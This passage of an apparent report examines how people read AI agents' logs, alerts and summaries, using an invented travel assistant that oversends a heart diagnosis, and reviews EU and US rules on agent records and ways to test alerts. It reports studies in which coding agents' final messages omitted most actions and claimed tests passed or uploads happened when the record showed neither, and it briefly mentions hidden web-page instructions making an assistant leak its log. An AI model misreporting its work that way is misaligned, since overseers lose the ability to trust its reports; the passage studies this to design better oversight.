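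The remaining record can be sensitive too, since "health answer to an insurer" reveals something even without the answer. The maker could start a new chain each year and eventually delete the whole of the old one. Apart from any legal minimum, Shi and DiFranzo recommend keeping evidence long enough for people to discover a problem, with different periods for different kinds of action. They also recommend preserving the relevant entries once a dispute begins. For the trip, the maker might keep seat preferences for a few weeks and the health answer until the time for insurance claims has passed.

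Access to the log matters as much as retention. The assistant needs to add entries but has little need to read the whole log. If it had full access, hidden instructions in a web page could make it send the log to an attacker. Companies, however, face the problem of too little access. In *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, Wagner and Mushahwar advise them to check whether their contracts entitle them to the agent logs they would need in a payment dispute.

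Shi and DiFranzo propose showing different people different views of the same record. Developers would see errors and detailed steps, auditors the permissions and rule versions, and users the consequential actions and what they can still change. Someone who never used the agent would see only the action that involved them, the reason given for it, the company responsible and how to get it corrected. The traveller's companion could learn that the airline has their passport number without seeing anything about the traveller's heart.

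## How people read logs, and how to make them readable

An accurate log helps the traveller only if they open it and find the transfer that matters. People who work with agents often ask for logs, but there is much less evidence that they read them. In experiments, even people who set out to check an agent's work missed many of its mistakes.

### Wanting a log and opening one

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a picture of the file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

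Logs are easy to ask for but take time to read. Two thirds of all 115 respondents said they check an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. But 42.1% of the 107 said they sometimes cut short or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than "a user benefiting from AI". These people check code for a living, so a traveller would probably read less.

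Nobody appears to have published figures on how often people open an AI agent's log. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong.

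This suggests that people keep some watch on an agent while it works. It doesn't show that they read the record afterwards, since someone can interrupt the agent after seeing a bad result on screen.

Google's My Activity page, an older kind of log, lists a person's searches, viewing history and other activity, and lets them delete entries. Google's *California Privacy Rights Report* reports that users in the United States made about 60.9 million deletions through the page in 2025 and used a separate tool to download their personal data about 9 million times. That year, Google received 520 formal requests from Californians asking what data it held. If Californians made an eighth of the downloads, roughly their share of the US population, they used the download tool about 2,000 times as often as they made formal requests.

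The report counts requests, so one person who deletes entries every week adds 52 requests a year, and someone who only looks at the page adds none. Still, people seem far more likely to press a button than to write to a company, so a transfer log should put a button for the remedy next to each entry.

Looking at a log can also reassure people. *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* surveyed 153 people about Google's *My Activity* page. Most already knew that Google collected data about them, but the volume and detail surprised them. After seeing the page, they were less concerned about the collection and saw more benefit in it. Only 25% said they would change any setting or behaviour.

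Some of them may have had good reason to relax, because a long list of old searches can be duller than people feared. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (2023) proposes another explanation, that dashboards list the data a company has collected without connecting it to how the company uses it. If that is right, a bare list of transfers could also reassure the traveller, even if one of its sixty harmless-looking lines contained a diagnosis.

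### Finding mistakes faster without finding more

The best evidence on how people read an agent's trace comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user a written account of each step alongside screenshots.

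In the opening study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and then reviewed its work. They found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after a break. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

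The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a finished task. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The last was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

| Presentation | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
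|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

Each presentation came with different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect harder questions. But participants' explanations suggest that the flowchart did badly because it shows the process and hides mistakes within each step. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". With the checklist, some participants lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and went back to the full trace.

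For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant step. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

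The new display improved accuracy even less than those figures suggest. The published results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The entire difference came from two correct answers that they rejected with the old one. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be chance, and the rise in confidence is barely statistically significant.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklists made people too confident. They had prepared the checklists by hand and ticked every requirement that the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even if the claim was false. A transfer log could mislead people in the same way. If a program labelled the long reply to Northgate "travel details" and ticked it, the traveller would be surer that nothing was wrong.

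### Checking the wrong thing

People can also spend real effort on checking and never look at the part that contains the mistake. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. This gave 71 usable cases:

| What the participant did | Cases |
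|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Tested a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without testing a specific risk, bringing the total to 28 of 71 (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect unfixed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

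The largest drop-off was between checking the agent's work at all and running a check that could reveal the error. One task was to add up a customer's approved charges and subtract refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with cancelled charges would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 cases, participants did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code.

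The traveller could make the same mistake with the log. They might correctly confirm that Northgate is a real insurer, that the message went out during the booking and that a quote came back, and still miss that the assistant had sent too much. To notice this, they would have to compare the assistant's answer with Northgate's question. The experiment involved code, so applying it to logs is an inference, but it is a good reason to show the question and answer side by side.

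Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after learning what they had missed. More of their checks led them to the defect, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement. A product could similarly show the traveller an example of a message that contained too much information, which would probably help more than a reminder to review the log.

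Seeing an agent fail may make people more cautious only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a successful task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that the best time to offer the log is right after something has gone wrong.

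### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Many people will read only the message that the agent writes when it finishes, not the trace or the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the software's record of what the agent had done in 5,115 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message contained four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model that saw only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the record.

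A summary has to leave things out, and many of the missing actions were probably routine. But the steps that matter for privacy are easy to omit because they are only a means to an end. "I've booked your flights, hotel and insurance" would be a fair summary of the traveller's day, but it mentions none of the 60 transfers.

A short summary is also not a useful sign of trouble. The agent's message left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of its actions when developers later changed or removed its code than when they kept it. The traveller could not tell from a brief message that the log needed checking that day.

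In some messages, agents made claims that the record did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported uploading its changes, but the record contained no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not estimate how common such claims are, because the model they used to check them agreed poorly with a person's judgement.

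The researchers could also compare the agent's plan, actions and final message in 2,327 sessions. When the agent kept to its plan, the message matched its actions. The further it departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan rather than the actions. If this carries over to personal assistants, an assistant that planned to send Northgate a plain "yes" and then sent the diagnosis might report only the "yes" in its summary.

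As with alerts, the software should therefore take its facts from the record and label the message the agent wrote as the agent's. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also recommend marking any claimed outcome that no recorded action verifies. If the assistant reports that Northgate has deleted the diagnosis, the traveller should be able to open Northgate's confirmation or see that there isn't one.

### A day as a raw list

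Suppose that the screening program let the long reply to Northgate through without asking. Seven of the day's 60 entries might look like this in a log made for developers:

| Time | Call | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:58:31 | search_rooms | hbr-pms-02 | dates, guests=2 |
| 10:58:40 | search_rooms | lume-stay | dates, guests=2 |
| 11:02:15 | get_quote | cvr-api | dates, ages |
| 11:04:02 | message_send | ng-quote-agent | task 7f31, 34 characters |
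| 11:06:19 | message_send | ng-quote-agent | task 7f31, 76 characters |
| 11:07:50 | search_rooms | hbr-pms-02 | dates, guests=2, late=1 |
| 11:08:03 | hold_fare | skl-air | names, fare ID |

The diagnosis is in the fifth row, and that entry differs from the one above it only in length. At five seconds an entry, the traveller would need five minutes a day to read all 60. If one transfer in 1,000 is harmful, the traveller would read for about 83 minutes for each harmful one, and might not recognise it.

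Developers have this problem on a much larger scale. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents that carry out AI research, describes logs of more than 40 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and calls reading them by hand infeasible. Reading that much would take a person about 2,000 hours at an ordinary speed. The project instead uses software that helps people look for unusual behaviour.

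### Grouping, maps and search

Designers can make the list easier to read by tagging its entries. *Agent ATO* (2026) turns a coding agent's log into a timeline of blocks tagged by activity, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. Users can filter by tag and still see when each block happened. A traveller's log could offer similar filters for "health", "payment" and "other people's data".

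Grouping by recipient would suit the traveller better than chronological order because it shows which companies know what. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers also decided faster with organised evidence than with a chronological log. But with grouping, the traveller can no longer see that the assistant opened the clinic's letter five minutes before it wrote to Northgate, so each group should link back to the timeline.

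The practitioner who wanted to see where an agent "went" was asking for a map. *AgentSpy* (2026) produces something close to one for coding agents. It filters the operating system's record down to the calls that start a program, open a file or connect to another computer, and turns them into a graph that people can compare between runs. A map for the traveller could put them in the centre, with a line to each company labelled with the data it received. The poor results for flowcharts are a reason for caution, although those diagrams showed the agent's process and this one would show where the data ended up.

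Companies in a chain could also supply handoff records, which are short, plain-language statements of what one agent passed to another and why. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that communication between agents may drift beyond what people can read, in which case showing the exact message will no longer be enough. A program could write these records by filling in a fixed sentence from the logged fields, such as "The hotel's agent gave your card details to its payment company at 15:12 to take the deposit." The records wouldn't rely on the agent's own account, but they would be only as accurate as the fields.

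With search, the traveller could ask "Who has my passport number?" without reading the rest of the log. Three participants in the study of shorter presentations thought that searching the trace in ordinary language would help, while another worried that it would create new misunderstandings. That worry is reasonable if a model answers in its own words, because it could omit or invent things just as the agents' summaries did, so the search should return the log entries themselves. An empty result should also come with a warning, because the log might have mislabelled a message and usually doesn't cover what companies pass on to others.

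### Watching the data move

Zheng and colleagues argue that users need to see a risk in time to intervene, so records read afterwards are not enough. Their monitor therefore shows the agent's data flows and AUDAGENT's warnings live on a browser page. Users can also add rules to AUDAGENT, such as a list of forbidden words.

But a live display helps only while somebody is watching, and people use an assistant so that they don't have to watch. If the assistant answers an insurer while its user is asleep, the page is no more useful than a log. AUDAGENT can also block some highly sensitive data, such as social security numbers, whether or not anyone has the page open.

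A live display could be more useful for learning. A traveller who watches the assistant book one trip would see what data each company asks for, and could write better standing rules afterwards. This resembles the recording period that Little Snitch suggests before it starts prompting the user, except that here a person is present to stop a bad transfer.

### The same day, arranged for the traveller

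The company names and figures below are invented. A readable view of the same day could begin like this:

> **23 May: 60 transfers to 12 companies**
>
> **Health data**
>
> Northgate Travel Insurance received your heart diagnosis, your medicine and the name of your clinic at 11:06.
>
> Northgate's question: "Treatment for a heart condition in the past two years? Details optional."
>
> Your assistant's answer: "Yes. Atrial fibrillation, treated with bisoprolol at Riverside Heart Clinic."
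>
> [Ask Northgate to delete the details] [Never send more than a company asks for] [Open the full entry]
>
> **Another person's data**
>
> Skylark Air received Sam's passport number at 14:20. Sam agreed to this on 20 May.
>
> **Blocked**
>
> Your assistant tried to tell the Harbour Hotel about your heart condition. The message was not sent.

Below it, a table would account for all 60 transfers:

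| Company | What it received | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Skylark Air | Both travellers' names and passport numbers, dates | 14 |
| Harbour Hotel | Your name, dates, card details, request for a quiet room | 9 |
| Northgate Travel Insurance | Your name, dates, diagnosis, medicine, clinic | 6 |
| Two other insurers | Dates, ages | 8 |
| Seven airlines and hotels you did not book | Dates, number of guests | 23 |

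The question and the answer appear together, so the traveller can see the problem without having to think of comparing them. The buttons let them act while they are still looking at the entry. Northgate may refuse to delete the details, but the new rule will apply to the next insurer.

Fixed rules put health data, other people's data and blocked messages at the top. The screening program's verdict would be a poor guide to what belongs there, because the program had already let the diagnosis through. There are no green ticks, since a tick would show the traveller only that the same program had found nothing wrong.

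A wrong label could still hide the health entry from this view. The software could reduce this risk by keeping messages it cannot classify in a separate group and by showing a few randomly chosen routine messages in full each day. If it showed five a day, a mislabelled diagnosis would have about a one in 12 chance of appearing.

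## What the law requires to be notified, recorded and shown

None of the main European or American laws obliges an assistant's maker to give the traveller a daily page like this one. Several require something narrower:

| Law | Who must act | What an ordinary user gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Makers of high-risk systems and organisations that use them | No alert, and no right to see the log |
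| EU AI Act, transparency rule (since August 2026) | Makers of AI systems that deal with people | Notice that they are dealing with an AI |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Companies that decide why and how to use personal data | A general notice, a record on request, and an alert after a serious breach |
| EU payment rules | Banks and other payment firms | An approval prompt and a record |
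| Oregon's privacy law | Larger companies | A list of recipients on request |
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | Makers of agents that act for users on large platforms | A record, if the bill passes |

### Whether an assistant counts as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, reserves its logging and oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. This label covers a whole system and depends mainly on its intended use, rather than on the risk of any particular data transfer. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if no data leaves the employer, while an assistant that sends a diagnosis to an insurer may not be. Nannini and colleagues, who match types of agent to EU laws, place assistants that manage email and book travel under the GDPR and the AI Act's transparency rule, not among the high-risk systems.

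The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes this less certain. If a maker presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's purpose and classify it as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this if the advertising promoted such uses. An assistant sold for "everything in your life" could therefore be classified as high-risk, because its purpose would include choosing between job applicants. An assistant sold only for travel would be less likely to be. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers linked agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

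The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, officials say the Act's existing definitions cover agents, though they call their own thinking "only preliminary". But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act, which was written before agents came into wide use, faces "significant obstacles" in governing them.

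*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

### Who keeps the logs, and who sees them

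The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can spot risks and monitor the system in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires makers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum could be too short for a traveller who books in May, flies in December and then disputes a claim.

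The Act calls organisations that use a high-risk system deployers, and gives them similar duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. None of these rules gives ordinary users access to the log, and a traveller who uses an assistant privately doesn't count as a deployer.

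The traveller might learn more from the insurer. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses of AI. If Northgate used AI to price health cover, it would have to tell the traveller so, and the traveller could ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affected them. Travel insurance may fall outside this category, even though it often includes medical cover.

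The transparency rule applies to ordinary assistants, but it protects the people they contact. The European Commission lists agents among the systems whose makers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI. If Matt Robb had sold his keyboard in the EU, the rule would have entitled the buyer to know that an AI was writing, but it would not have entitled Robb to know that his address was about to be shared.

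### When the overseer takes the blame

The AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, monitor and stop them. Nannini and colleagues argue that when an irreversible action, such as emailing a third party, carries an unacceptable remaining risk, checking afterwards is not enough and the system needs to prompt a person first. But the Act requires intervention only where appropriate and proportionate, so it doesn't require a prompt for every email.

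A required overseer can also protect the company more than the public. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Fink also sees an inverse relationship between the intensity of oversight and other safeguards. A company that can point to a person with an "Approve" button has less reason to invest in testing or blocking.

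It could be unfair to hold people solely responsible for whatever they approve. In the experiment, professional testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands, most of which a screening program would have blocked. Under such a rule, the testers would have taken the blame for 910 commands, and the maker could have left the program out without legal consequences. Meta used similar reasoning when it found that Muse had kept to Robb's settings, although he is a consumer and the AI Act gave him no oversight role.

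Still, if the traveller reads Northgate's question and the full reply, ignores "Send only 'Yes'" and approves sending the diagnosis, the maker should not be liable. Holding it liable would encourage it to block transfers that people want. A fairer test is whether an ordinary person could have recognised the problem from what the alert showed. Applying that test requires a log of the alert's contents as well as the answer to it.

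The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for harm from defective software even without proof of fault. But the rules do not count a privacy violation alone as damage. A traveller whose diagnosis was disclosed, but who lost nothing else, would have to rely on the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

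### What the GDPR gives the user

Most GDPR duties fall on the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. Northgate is the controller of the data it receives. The assistant's maker is probably a controller too, at least for some of the data, although it could argue that it only follows the traveller's instructions. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so the traveller probably has no duties under it.

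When a controller collects data, it must name the recipients or their categories. A privacy notice at sign-up that lists "travel companies and insurers" can be enough, so this duty does not require an alert for each transfer. But a company that receives someone's data from another source must generally inform that person within a month, so the airline may have to write to Sam, the companion.

The right of access is the closest the law comes to giving the traveller a transfer log. The traveller can ask for a copy of their data, the purposes of its use and its recipients, and the controller normally has a month to answer. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people can ask for the actual recipients, not just categories of recipient, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is plainly unfounded or excessive. In another 2023 case, about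 a Finnish bank, it held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data.

So the law entitles the traveller to much of what a good log contains. But they have to ask for it, and the answer may arrive weeks after the trip. They would also need to ask the recipients about onward transfers, because the maker may not know of them.

Controllers must also keep written records of their processing, with some exemptions for smaller organisations. These records describe categories of data and recipients, and the controller must show them to the data protection authority on request. They need not include an entry for each transfer, and the user has no right to them.

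The GDPR's nearest equivalent of an alert is the breach notification. The controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is high. European regulators treat misdirected emails as breaches, so a diagnosis sent to the wrong company would probably be one too. The long reply to Northgate is harder to classify because it went to the right company through a channel that worked as designed.

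The 72-hour notification period starts only when the controller becomes aware of the breach, so it does not start if the only evidence is in a log that nobody reads.

Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent reading an inbox to draft replies processes the content of communications, so the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects their confidentiality, applies alongside the GDPR. The directive generally requires the consent of "the users concerned". These could include the friends and relatives who wrote the emails, and an assistant could not easily ask them all.

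### Data protection authorities on agents

Two national authorities commented specifically on AI agents in February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The Dutch authority warned that highly autonomous agents with broad access create serious risks, for which the organisation deploying them remains fully accountable. The Spanish authority took the same view of responsibility in 71 pages of guidance. It also wants agents' memory to keep different activities and users separate, follow strict retention periods and allow erasure. A travel assistant that kept all its notes in one file would meet these three requirements poorly.

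The Spanish guidance also adopts a "rule of 2", which draws on work by Simon Willison and Meta. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of the following:

- processing untrusted input
- accessing sensitive data
- taking autonomous action that affects people

The health answer combines them all, because the assistant reads a question from an outside agent, opens the clinic's letter and sends a reply. This wording comes closer than anything else from these authorities to requiring an approval prompt, but its effect depends on what "accessing" means. If it means having access, an assistant connected to the mailbox would need oversight for nearly all of its 60 daily transfers, whereas if it means using sensitive data in the task at hand, only the few high-risk transfers would need it.

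The maker can also comply without a prompt by removing one of the three features. For example, the maker could block the assistant's access to the mailbox while it talks to an insurer, and the traveller could type "yes" themselves.

It is also unclear what counts as oversight. Muse had Robb's address, read messages from strangers and replied on its own. All Robb did was press "Allow Always" once. If such a standing permission satisfies the rule, the rule would not have helped him.

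### The American bill and Oregon's list

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the most relevant proposal is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the June draft would require agents that act for users on large online platforms to keep real-time records of their actions. The agents would have to give the user these records unless the user had told them to delete them. They would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

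The draft would go further than the AI Act by giving ordinary users the record itself. However, "real-time" describes when the agent writes the record, and the summary sets no deadline or format for giving it to users. The duty might also not apply to an agent that never used a large platform, even if that agent regularly shared health data with insurers.

Under the draft, agents could not delegate their authority without the user's "express, specific, and revocable consent". The assistant would need permission before it let another agent book hotels with the traveller's card. Answering Northgate's agent shares data but delegates no authority, so it probably would not need that consent. But the draft also forbids actions that conflict with the user's directions. The traveller had written "Only tell companies what they ask for", so sending the full diagnosis could break that rule, and the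 record would help to prove it.

Senator Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5051, in the U.S. Senate in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that, under the bill, NIST would identify or develop standards for limited-scope, revocable consent and for auditing agents' actions. The bill leaves open who pays when an agent misunderstands a request. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive room than the user expected. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

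Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since July 2024, lets residents ask larger companies which specific third parties, other than individuals, received their personal data. California's law requires companies to disclose only the categories of third parties. But a company answering a request under the Oregon law may instead list every third party it has given anyone's data to, so the traveller could get hundreds of names without learning which of them know about the heart condition. It is also unclear how the right applies to transfers that an agent makes on the user's instructions.

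### Amount and payee, data and recipient

European payment law is the most developed model of a mandatory prompt. Under the second Payment Services Directive, customers must usually prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the bank must also show the amount and the payee, and the customer must approve again if either changes.

The payment firm must also tell the customer the amount and give enough information to identify the payment, and customers can ask for this at least monthly. If a customer denies having authorised a payment, the firm's record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that they did. This rule partly addresses the liability sponge problem.

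The rules also limit the number of prompts. Banks can skip the check for online payments of up to €30 until these total €100 or reach five in a row, depending on which limit the bank applies. Customers can also put payees on a trusted list.

A similar rule for personal data could require the assistant to show the exact data and the recipient, and limit the approval to those. It could allow routine transfers without a prompt but require one after several to the same company, since small disclosures add up. The comparison with payments is limited because the number of disclosures doesn't measure their importance the way a total in euros measures spending. One sentence about a diagnosis can matter more than a hundred seat preferences. Banks can also refund money, whereas disclosed data is hard to take back. Finally, payment checks mainly stop impostors, while the traveller's problem is an authorised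 assistant that shares too much.

### Keeping a record and making it readable

A company can meet a record-keeping duty with a log that no user could understand. For example, the raw entry for the long reply to Northgate is "message_send, ng-quote-agent, task 7f31, 76 characters". It is an automatic record of an event, which the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. It might also meet the requirements of Warner's draft, since it records an action and the user could have a copy.

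The GDPR requires a controller's notices to people and answers to their access requests to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. This rule does not apply to the controller's internal logs.

A duty to keep records is easier to enforce than a duty to make them readable. An inspector can check whether a log exists and how far back it goes, but judging whether it is readable takes more work, and a company can defend almost any design as clear. Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by prescribing the content, as payment law does. Each entry would give the company's ordinary name, the data sent, the reason and the date.

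A duty to provide readable entries should also cover the raw version, because a program can mislabel a message. Nannini and colleagues want records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, but warn that excessive logging could create a surveillance system that breaks the GDPR's limits on collecting data.

### Should alerts be mandatory?

One argument for a legal duty to notify is that makers left to themselves will tend to send too few privacy alerts. Alerts that annoy customers reduce the maker's sales, but if a diagnosis leaks, the traveller suffers most of the harm. Users cannot easily correct this by shopping around, because they seldom find out about transfers they were not told of. A duty would also cover people who never open the settings, and a common format would make alerts easier to recognise.

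The main objection is that people stop reading alerts as they repeat, and a legal duty could make this worse. If regulators fine companies for missing alerts but not for needless ones, the safest policy for companies is to ask about every transfer. With the invented figures used earlier, prompting a tired traveller about all 60 transfers does more harm than good, but prompting only about the three high-risk ones is still worthwhile.

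Cookie banners are an example of this problem. EU law requires consent for most tracking cookies, which led almost every website to show a prompt. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission now proposes to reduce these consent requirements and let browsers answer the prompts automatically.

A mandatory prompt could also shift blame to users, since every approval gives the maker evidence that the user agreed. A uniform list of alerts would suit some people badly because people disagree widely about sharing an itinerary or a passport.

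These objections are strongest against a broad duty. A narrower duty could cover a short list of transfers, such as health data and other people's identity documents, and let the maker either block them or ask the user to approve them. The law could specify what the prompt must show and provide that the user's approval is not a complete defence for the maker. All other transfers would need only a readable log entry.

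Even a narrow duty could produce prompts that comply with the law but that nobody reads. Regulators could instead set a target for results and require makers to show how many harmful transfers their alerts and screening programs stop. That would leave the design to the makers, but it would work only if regulators could reliably measure the results.

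## Testing whether the alerts and the log work

A regulator that set such a target would need to know how many harmful transfers people stop. Records of ordinary use can't show this, so a test needs to include some transfers that the tester already knows should be stopped or allowed.

### Planting a harmless imitation

The assistant's maker can plant an imitation of a dangerous transfer among the real ones. An alert could show a diagnosis on its way to Northgate while the "Send" button sends nothing, much as Anthropic changed only the displayed text in its experiment with 1,053 testers. A full test could run as follows:

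1. Write the cases in pairs. One is harmful, such as the full diagnosis in reply to a yes-or-no question. The other is a legitimate near-twin, such as a plain "Yes" to the same question.
2. Choose at random whether each person meets a planted case early, among their first ten prompts, or late, after their fiftieth. If someone turns the prompts off before a late case arrives, count it as a miss, because a real transfer would have gone through.
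3. Show the case in the usual alert, on the usual device, at an ordinary time of day.
4. Record the answer and how long it took. For a notification, record whether the person paused the assistant or withdrew its permission, and after how many minutes, since more data leaves in the meantime.
5. Tell the person at once that it was a test, and what the right answer was.

Random timing avoids the doubt about Anthropic's late group, who may have been quick clickers from the start.

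*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends similar tests for companies, using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses. For real past cases, it suggests first giving reviewers plenty of time to establish the right answer, then measuring what they catch under their normal workload. The difference is an estimate of how much they miss because of the workload.

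### Detection and bias

The *unsafe approval rate* is the share of harmful requests that people approve. Someone who refuses every request scores 0%, but their assistant can't do useful tasks such as booking a trip. Testers should therefore always also report the share of legitimate transfers that people approve, as Hossain and colleagues did for their four screens.

These two rates mix two separate quantities. *Detection* is how well a person tells harmful transfers from legitimate ones, and *bias* is how readily they refuse regardless of which is which. Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, separates them. Let H be the share of harmful transfers that a person refuses and F the share of legitimate ones. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below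 it. Then:

detection: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

If d′ is 0, the person does no better than chance. A positive c is a leaning towards approval, and a negative c a leaning towards refusal. Three invented reviewers illustrate the difference:

| Reviewer | Harmful approved | Legitimate approved | Detection (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 16% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
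| Trusting | 50% | 84% | 1 | +0.5 |
| Observant | 16% | 84% | 2 | 0 |

The suspicious reviewer approves a third as many harmful transfers as the trusting one but is no better at recognising them. A frightening red warning could make trusting users suspicious, which would look like better judgement to anyone measuring only the unsafe approval rate.

Applying the formulas to Hossain and colleagues' results shows that d′ rises from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the organised evidence, while c falls from 0.75 to 0.19. The organised evidence, their best screen, therefore improved judgement and made people readier to refuse. These figures pool the answers of 20 people per screen, so they describe the group, not any one reviewer.

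### How much a small test can prove

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Another 1,053 people would have given a slightly different number. For a share p among n people, the usual estimate of the uncertainty is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

That is about two percentage points either way here, and the more refined Wilson interval gives 11.6% to 15.8%. The study's artificial setting is therefore a much bigger concern than chance, and no interval accounts for it.

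A perfect score on a small test can be misleading. Suppose a maker plants 20 harmful transfers and people catch them all. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)²⁰, which is still 5% when m is about 14%. The maker can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that people miss less than about 14% of harmful transfers. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the maker would need people to catch 299 in a row.

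Tests of a single person are even less informative. If the traveller got one planted case a month and caught six of the 12 in a year, the true catch rate could be from about 25% to 75%. Makers should use such tests to judge an alert's design across many users rather than to grade individuals.

Comparing two designs takes the largest samples. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the full log and organised evidence differed by about eight percentage points (32.5% against 24.2%). By the standard formula, a test needs about 450 independent decisions per design to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap like this. The study had 120 harmful decisions for each. One person's decisions resemble each other, so six decisions from each of 75 people provide less information than one from each of 450. A test with 100 people in each group could probably confirm a larger difference, such as the fall Anthropic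 reported from 17% early in a session to 5% late.

### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have long tested screeners with *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The system then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million such images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years.

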